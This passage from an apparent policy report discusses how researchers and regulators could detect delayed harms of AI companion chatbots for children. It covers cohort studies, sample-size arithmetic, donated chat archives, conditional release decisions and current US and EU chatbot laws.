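Both cities changed other rules at about the same time. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* announces an end to individual screen time up to second grade and recommends daily caps of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), the mayor thanks the state's governor for her efforts to ban phones and social media in schools. K-12 Dive reports that Los Angeles introduced its own screen limits a year after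 a phone ban. If students concentrate better, any of these measures could be the cause. The most useful comparison districts would have similar rules on phones and screens but none on AI.

Those districts may change. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up to sign a pledge demanding a three-year moratorium. The large number of pupils can also mislead investigators. A new reading curriculum in New York would affect all 600,000 children there at once, so for many purposes investigators have two cases rather than nearly a million.

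The limits may be too short to reveal a late harm. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by May (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). This time, New York's advisers will deliver their recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. Test scores might show an effect on learning by then. To detect later effects, somebody has to keep a list of which children were in which schools, so that investigators can find them at 20 or 25.

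New York could get better evidence from its high schools. Up to 50,000 pupils, about one in six, may join pilots of five AI tools. Any high school can apply, and officials will review each application separately, so the schools that take part will probably be unusually keen. If more apply than the city can accept, a lottery would turn the pilots into a randomised trial at almost no extra cost. But the exposure is small, since fifteen minutes a week with Quill, the writing tool, comes to about nine hours in a school year.

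### How often to measure, and how many people

Li and colleagues argue that researchers need repeated observations to tell whether an assistant isolates its users or isolated people turn to it. Surveys four months apart, as in Folk and Dunn's study, can miss a great deal in between, but people who receive a questionnaire every week soon stop answering. A reasonable compromise would be to log use continuously, send a short questionnaire every three to six months, and test participants without AI once a year.

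Extra surveys also make each person's score more reliable, with diminishing returns. If answers have a correlation of 0.6 between surveys, averaging two surveys reduces the number of people needed by 20%, averaging four reduces it by 30%, and no number of surveys could reduce it by more than 40%.

Investigators usually choose a sample size that gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect they care about (80% *power*), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Suppose *p*₁ is the share of non-users who have the late outcome and *p*₂ is the share of users. The number of people needed in each group is then about:

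*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. If AI use raises the risk of persistent loneliness from 5% to 6%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 people.

| What the study has to detect | People to enrol per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 5% to 6% | 8,150 |
| The same rise, with 30% of people lost | 11,650 |
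| The same rise, when half the recorded users barely use AI | 31,000 |
| A doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| A fall from 6% to 5%, among the one user in five who stops when prompted | 218,000 |

Poor exposure records are more damaging than heavy dropout. If half the people listed as users hardly use AI, the measured rate among listed users falls from 6% to 5.5%, and the study has to be almost four times as large. With 30% dropout as well, each group needs about 44,600 people. Accurate logs could easily save more money than they cost.

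The last row shows why prompting works best for a company with millions of users. A prompt that only one person in five follows lowers the overall risk from 6% to 5.8%, and no university could afford to recruit enough people to detect a difference that small.

Investigators can study fewer people if they compare average scores instead of counting severe cases. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the top 5% count as severe. If everyone became lonelier by 0.09 SD, the share of severe cases would rise to 6%, and investigators could detect the change in the average with about 1,950 people per group. But this works only if the harm is widespread. If one person in a hundred became lonelier by 2 SD and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.02 SD, and investigators would need about 39,000 people per group. Planning to both compare averages and count severe cases is therefore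 worthwhile.

### Cohorts that already exist

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study could provide results sooner than a new cohort. Between 2016 and 2018, it enrolled 11,876 American children aged 9 to 11, and it is due to follow them until they are about 19 or 20, as *Directory of Public Datasets for Youth Mental Health* notes. Most were between 13 and 17 when ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers had already measured their mental health and thinking skills for several years.

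The study's record of AI use is less certain. ABCD Study documentation lists a screen-time questionnaire for young people and data from Fitbit activity trackers. The questionnaire dates from before ChatGPT. *Youth screen use in the ABCD® study* (Bagot, Tomko and colleagues, 2022) describes how its answers were reconciled between the first visit and the second year. It is unclear whether the ABCD Study now counts time with chatbots separately. If it doesn't, it may record time spent talking to an AI companion only as general screen use.

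The study's size also limits what it can detect. If the participants split evenly into users and non-users and all of them stayed, it could detect a difference of about 0.05 SD in a score, but not a rise from 5% to 6% in the rate of an outcome. Analyses that need complete answers include fewer people. *Does later chronotype cause poorer adolescent mental health?* used ABCD data to study sleep timing and included about 2,700 people, partly because results from the latest visit were available for only 4,754. With 2,700 people, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.11 SD.

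Generation New Era, a new national birth cohort study in the United Kingdom, is designed to follow children born in 2026. They could encounter AI from infancy, in toys or through parents who ask a chatbot why the baby is crying. As with ABCD, it is unclear how much detail about AI the researchers will collect. The children will turn 13 in 2039, too late for the study to inform decisions about today's teenagers.

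The surveys with the best questions about AI do not follow respondents over time. The Digital Wellness Lab's questionnaire is anonymous, which probably encourages honest answers but means nobody can contact the same teenagers in 2030. Adding its questions to the next visits of an existing cohort study would cost little and give researchers both answers about AI and long-term follow-up.

### Donated conversations

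Questionnaires cannot capture how a chatbot talked to someone, so investigators need the conversations themselves. Stored conversations would be the counterpart of the physical samples that ABCD researchers already keep. The ABCD Study's *ABCD Youth Protocol Summary* (2023) lists blood, hair and baby teeth.

Companies own most long-term conversation data, but Mitchell and colleagues point to a growing number of schemes through which people can donate their chats. Donated chats have a clear advantage over a trial because they have already taken place, and people may talk differently when they know researchers are reading. But donors may delete embarrassing chats first, and people willing to donate at all are probably unusual.

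Storing chatbot conversations raises stronger privacy objections than storing blood. People who confide in a chatbot often describe a partner's drinking or a friend's abortion, and the partner or friend never agreed to be in the study. Removing names may not help if the story identifies them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may disclose more in free text than they meant to. They recommend *dynamic consent*, in which researchers keep asking participants for permission as the study goes on. This seems essential for children, who should be able to withdraw at 18 the consent their parents gave for them at eight.

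Mitchell and colleagues also suggest technical protections. In federated logging, the analysis runs on the user's own device and only summaries leave it. In local differential privacy, the device adds random noise to the data before sending it. Both would protect people well, but they would limit researchers' ability to answer new questions later, which is what made the stored blood so valuable. With federated logging, a researcher in 2050 would have only the summaries that someone designed in 2027. Restricted access to the full text may therefore be the better choice for volunteers who understand the risk. ABCD offers a model. Researchers must sign a data use agreement and complete training before they can apply to use its secure data system, according to *ABCD Newsletter Summer 2026* (ABCD Study, 2026).

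Even a complete archive would leave out much of a person's life. Li and colleagues note that logs do not contain the advice people got elsewhere or what they made of a reply. The logs record only exposure, so investigators still have to measure the outcome separately.

### How the evidence disappears

Even a study that starts well can lose what it needs, beginning with the models, which are often retired within months. Investigators can prepare for this by running the same few hundred test conversations on every version at launch and saving the replies. Someone could then work out years later how flattering or warm a retired model was, even if the developer had not kept a copy.

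Participants also drop out. *Self-control during childhood and mental health at age 15–16* describes an Amsterdam birth cohort that invited 12,373 pregnant women, of whom 8,266 returned the first questionnaire. By the time the children were five or six, 4,582 took part, 37% of those invited. Recruiting more people can make up for the lost numbers, but not for the bias that arises when some groups drop out more than others. Suppose 6% of users and 5% of non-users become persistently lonely. If 60% of the lonely users drop out but only 30% of everyone else does, the study will find loneliness in 3.5% of users and 5% of non-users, and AI will appear to protect people from loneliness.

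Non-users are also becoming scarce. If only 5% of a cohort avoided AI, investigators would need about 79,000 people in total to detect a rise in the rate of some harm from 5% to 6%, compared with 16,300 if the two groups were the same size. The remaining non-users would also be unusual, perhaps because of religion, poverty or strong opinions about technology. Investigators can still compare light with heavy users, but they can no longer learn what life without AI would have been like. Each year it therefore becomes harder to set up a randomised comparison.

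Finally, the company that holds the records may fail. Character.AI, whose users Zhang and colleagues followed for a year, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and then put its users' chats up for auction. It had stored every exchange on its servers, including conversations that people continued for weeks or months (TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026)).

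A group of state attorneys general had already told the court that it must deal with privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of data (Law360, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the auction. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the auction covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The buyer would get users' chats, including some in which they had described self-harm and suicidal thoughts to "therapist" characters. It would also get their profiles, their internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to some of them. The states argued that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests.

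Their objection is hard to fault, since the users had never agreed to a sale. But to connect a teenager's conversations with her health at 30, a researcher would need the same details that make the archive dangerous in a stranger's hands. In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The archive could therefore also have supported an unusually good comparison between users who had just turned 18 and kept their companions and users a few months younger who lost theirs.

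Before a sale like this, a court could require the company to offer each user a copy of their conversations and the option to donate them to a research archive. For minors, the archive could keep their conversations sealed until they turned 18 and could decide for themselves.

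## How should an evaluator decide before the late outcome is known?

An evaluator who has to advise a developer this month cannot wait for the results of a five-year study. The evaluator could recommend releasing the product to everyone, blocking it, or delaying it until there is better evidence. Staged and conditional releases are intermediate options. In a staged release, a small group gets the product first and everyone else waits for that group's results. In a conditional release, everyone gets it at once, but the developer must run a study and withdraw the product if the results are bad.

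Any of these choices can hurt somebody. Refusing a harmless, useful feature deprives people of its benefits, so the evaluator needs a way to weigh that loss against the harm a release might do.

### A worked decision

Suppose a companion chatbot has 10 million users, and its developer wants to let it remember past conversations. An evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that this memory feature would leave 300,000 users (3%) persistently lonely, and an 80% chance that it would harm nobody. Either way, the evaluator considers the feature's benefit to users as valuable as preventing 40,000 cases of persistent loneliness.

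If refusing the feature counts as zero, releasing it now is worth:

40,000 − 0.20 × 300,000 = −20,000 cases

Refusal is therefore better than immediate release, even though the feature is probably harmless.

Now suppose the developer can run a three-month trial first, which flags 80% of harmful features and clears 90% of harmless ones. There is a 4% chance that the feature is harmful and passes (0.20 × 0.20), and a 72% chance that it is harmless and passes (0.80 × 0.90). If the developer releases it only after a pass, the decision is worth:

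0.76 × 40,000 − 0.04 × 300,000 = +18,400 cases

But if the trial flags only 10% of harmful features, they pass just as often as harmless ones, and releasing after a pass is worth:

0.90 × 40,000 − 0.18 × 300,000 = −18,000 cases

On these figures, release makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about 13% (40,000 / 300,000). A pass in the good trial lowers that chance from 20% to about 5%. A pass in the poor trial leaves it at 20%, so a developer who is reassured by the pass and acts on it does almost as much expected damage as one who ran no trial.

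| Policy | Chance of releasing a harmful feature | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0 |
| Release now | 20% | −20,000 |
| Release after a pass, if the trial flags 80% of harmful features | 4% | +18,400 |
| Release after a pass, if it flags 10% | 18% | −18,000 |
| Release after a pass, if it flags none | 20% | −23,200 |

The surrogate paradox could produce the last row if whatever makes a feature harmful also improves its three-month results. The trial would then stop only harmless features, which is worse than having no trial.

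Releasing a feature that passes the trial is better than refusing it only if the trial flags at least 45% of harmful features. An evaluator who thought the trial equally likely to flag 80% or 10% of them would value a release after a pass at +200 cases, which is practically nothing. Evaluators of chatbots know even less than this evaluator, because nobody has shown that any early measure predicts a late outcome of AI use.

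### What should change the decision

The size of the benefit matters as much as the size of the harm. If the memory feature's benefit outweighed 60,000 cases of harm, releasing it immediately would be better than refusing it. A feature that helps people who have nobody else to talk to might reach that level, while one that makes small talk slightly smoother probably would not.

Reversibility can also change the answer. Suppose the harm and the benefit are both spread evenly over five years and stop when the developer removes the feature. If a study reveals the harm after two years and the developer acts at once, the feature causes 120,000 cases instead of 300,000, and users get 16,000 of the benefit. Immediate release is then worth:

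0.80 × 40,000 + 0.20 × (16,000 − 120,000) = +11,200 cases

But if the feature causes the harm in the first few months and the loneliness appears only in the fifth year, the study finds nothing at two years and the value stays at −20,000. Developers can switch off a feature in an afternoon, but that does not reverse its effects, just as stopping DES did not protect the daughters already exposed.

A staged release limits how many people are exposed before the late outcome is known. If 16% of users become persistently lonely without the feature and 19% with it, a study that keeps 10,000 people in each group for five years will almost certainly detect the difference. A harmful feature would then hurt about 300 people instead of 300,000. If everyone else loses half the benefit by waiting, this option is worth about 16,000 cases. Relying on the good three-month trial is worth slightly more, but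 it requires the evaluator to trust a surrogate. The staged release loses its advantage if the feature is obsolete by the time the results arrive.

Finally, the evaluator can treat vulnerable users differently. Suppose a tenth of the users are under 18, and they would get a tenth of the benefit but suffer half the harm. Releasing the feature to adults alone, without any trial, is worth 36,000 − 0.20 × 150,000 = +6,000 cases. If the feature passes the good trial, releasing it to adults alone is worth +21,360, compared with +18,400 for releasing it to everyone. This assumes that the developer can tell who is under 18.

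### Precaution and the cost of delay

These calculations give equal weight to causing a case of loneliness and failing to prevent one. Many people think causing harm is worse. If the evaluator gives each case the feature causes more than about 2.5 times the weight of each case it prevents, even the good trial no longer justifies release.

The *precautionary principle* is a formal rule for acting on such concerns. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. California's legislature passed a stricter version for chatbots, AB 1064, but it did not become law. The bill would have banned offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct (DLA Piper (2025)). This would have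 shifted the burden of proof from critics, who normally have to show that a product is dangerous, to developers, before children could use the product.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that backed the bill, argued that most teenagers already use AI companions and that research clearly shows the products are unsafe for them. Widespread use is the stronger argument for delayed harms, because most of a generation may have been exposed by the time a late effect appears. The claim about research goes too far if it refers to lasting effects, which hardly anyone has studied in children.

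Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a ban. A language model can produce almost any text, so few developers could show that theirs could never give a harmful reply. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, he also argued that the state cannot prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it. This is also a claim about a late outcome. Children who grow up without chatbots may be worse at using AI as adults, but there is no more long-term evidence for that than for the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

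Ambrose (2026) makes a fuller case against broad restrictions in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and should instead adopt parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. Limiting safeguards to documented harms is sensible when harms show up quickly, but when they are delayed, it means waiting until people have already been harmed, because nobody can document the harm sooner.

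The best evidence that delay causes deaths comes from cancer drugs that reached patients early through accelerated approval, but that route is reserved for serious conditions with few alternatives. A chatbot that supports suicidal people who cannot get therapy might have a comparable case for early release, but a companion chatbot for bored teenagers would not.

Delay is also wasteful unless someone uses the time to gather evidence. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* describes a California bill that would ban toys containing companion chatbots for children aged 12 and under until 2031. The ban would protect children while it lasted, but without a small trial, or children elsewhere who use the toys, legislators in 2031 would know little more about the late effects than they do now.

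### Matching the evidence to the product

Li and colleagues accept that long studies are expensive and can delay useful products. They propose that the evidence required should depend on the use the developer offers the product for and how it could plausibly cause harm. A tool for one isolated task would need much less evidence than a personal adviser that people consult for years. The developer would have to say which users it had studied, which version they used and how long it had followed them, but would not have to rule out every possible long-term harm.

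Until stronger evidence is available, Li and colleagues suggest that developers test safeguards that are easy to undo, such as letting users see and correct what the chatbot remembers about them. Developers would need stronger evidence of harm before adopting more restrictive measures, and would have to consider users who benefit from the product.

This is a reasonable compromise, but a developer could avoid the stricter requirements by describing a companion as a productivity tool. Folk and Dunn's surveys also suggest that many people use general assistants for company. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, deals with this by defining a companion chatbot largely by whether it can meet a user's social needs (LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025). An evaluator could go further by looking at how people use the product, and ask for more evidence if they confide in something sold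 as a homework helper.

### What conditional release would require

The record of accelerated approval suggests that a promise to study a product later is worth little unless someone settles the details before release.

The developer should name a specific late outcome in advance, such as the share of users who are persistently lonely after three years, so that it cannot later pick whichever questionnaire gives the most favorable results. The study should also measure the benefit, which is only an assumption in the worked example. Everyone Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed rejected approving drugs on safety alone, partly because companies would then have little incentive to prove that their drugs work.

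The money and the comparison group have to be in place on the day of release. Once every user has the feature, it is too late to withhold it from a random few. A model for checking this is the FDA's guidance, under which a confirmatory trial counts as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and shows progress towards finishing on time. For a chatbot, the developer could pay the whole cost into an independent fund, so that the study would continue even if the developer went bankrupt.

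A deadline works best if permission expires when the developer misses it. Accelerated approval does not expire this way, so a company can profit from finishing its trial late. If the memory feature switched off automatically after four years without results, the developer would have a strong reason to finish on time.

The parties should also agree in advance which results would end the release, because results are often ambiguous. The FDA gave accelerated approval to the liver drug Ocaliva in 2016. In 2024, confirmatory trials found no improvement in deaths or liver transplants, but a comparison with untreated patients outside the trials found one. The drug stayed on the market until 2025, when the FDA identified further safety problems and asked the company to withdraw it. The FDA also granted full approval to the muscular dystrophy treatment Elevidys for patients who could still walk, even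 though the confirmatory trial had missed its main target. It relied partly on secondary measures that the trial was not designed to test.

In the worked example, the memory feature's benefit is worth 40,000 cases among 10 million users, or 0.4 percentage points, so the feature does more harm than good if it raises persistent loneliness by more than that threshold. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 16% to 16.4% would take about 133,000 people in each group. A study of 10,000 per group would reliably detect the 3-point harm but could easily miss a smaller one that still outweighs the benefit. A developer could run the larger study as a holdout, but few outside researchers could afford it.

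Someone must also be able to withdraw the product, preferably someone other than the company that profits from it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block models it considered unsafe. Even a regulator with that power may find it hard to use. After several patients on Elevidys died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping the drug, then partly reversed itself when parents campaigned to get it back. People attached to an AI companion might fight just as hard to keep it, and losing it overnight could hurt some of them. The withdrawal plan should therefore include warning users and phasing the feature out.

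### What the law now requires

No rule in the table below requires a developer to find out how its users are doing years later.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Follow-up after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The high-risk requirements it monitors start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's performance and legal compliance |
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | No reports |
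| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026; reports start in July 2027 | Yearly count of crisis referrals, and a description of safety protocols |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties start in July 2027; first audits due by January 2029 | Audits every two years; a channel for reporting incidents |

Even the European duty, which sounds the most promising, covers only a system's lifetime. Under the current text, given in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers of "high-risk" systems must collect data on performance throughout that lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. If a provider retires a model after six months, the article doesn't require it to look for effects on former users five years later. Most companion chatbots probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway, since it mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams.

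The EU has also delayed the high-risk requirements through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The guidance could encourage longer studies of users, though the article would not require providers to run them.

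American states have concentrated on suicide and self-harm. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a machine (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $15,000 a day, but it does not have to report anything (Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

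California's SB 243 requires yearly reports but limits them to the number of crisis referrals and the company's protocols. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress. The law also forbids personal information in the reports, which protects users but prevents anyone from using the reports to trace them later.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is much more ambitious. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires a developer to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. It also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. For users under 18, memory and push notifications will be off by default, and use will be limited to one hour at a time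 and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Li and colleagues warn that shorter conversations alone would not prevent every gradual harm.

These precautions are reversible, and they should reduce children's exposure whether or not anyone proves a late harm. But they will produce little evidence about late harms. Auditors will check whether a company has followed the law and tested its safeguards, but need not examine how children fare over time. The law covers psychological harm only if it is "severe and reasonably foreseeable", which would probably exclude a small rise in loneliness across millions of children. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, and these could include many that specialise in AI companions.

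The law's data rules could both help and hinder future researchers. Companies must keep their audit documents for five years after a chatbot is retired, and conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years. But they must not share a child's personal information except for a few purposes, such as protecting users' safety. It is unclear whether that exception covers a long-term study.

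The public will also see less than the bill's sponsors first planned. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the April version would have required the state's attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. Under the final law, audit reports given to the attorney general are confidential, and companies post only a high-level summary.

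By the middle of 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws (MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Those in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 243, focus on disclosures and safety protocols (Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*). Both let individuals sue, but lawsuits are a poor remedy for a late harm that is also common without the chatbot. If the memory feature raised persistent loneliness from 16% to 19%, only about one in six of the lonely users would be lonely because of it, so none could easily show that the chatbot was more likely than not to blame.

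The draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws, so the state rules may not last. In Virginia, JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for a state commission on technology, recommends that any chatbot legislation help build the evidence base and that legislators review the law's effects once it is in force. A federal law could adopt both ideas.

### What developers do voluntarily

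Developers could follow their users without waiting for a law. At least one large developer, OpenAI, has taken part in research of this kind, as its staff helped write the paper on the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. OpenAI also supported SB 1119, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. It is unclear whether any developer has publicly committed to tracking users for several years.

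Developers have little business reason to track late outcomes. Anderson and colleagues write that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what a user did or solved the problem that prompted it. Finding out requires contacting people again, while revenue and retention figures arrive automatically and rise with continued use, even when a user would be better off using the product less. They propose that every provider offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being and judged by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards personal goals. A developer that offered this mode would have to start collecting some of the missing data, although the people who chose it would differ from those who did not.

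A voluntary study would be better than none, and a developer could begin one by keeping a holdout group for its next major feature. But unless a contract or law makes the commitment binding, the developer can cancel a five-year study in its second year, when costs are rising and there are no late outcomes to report.
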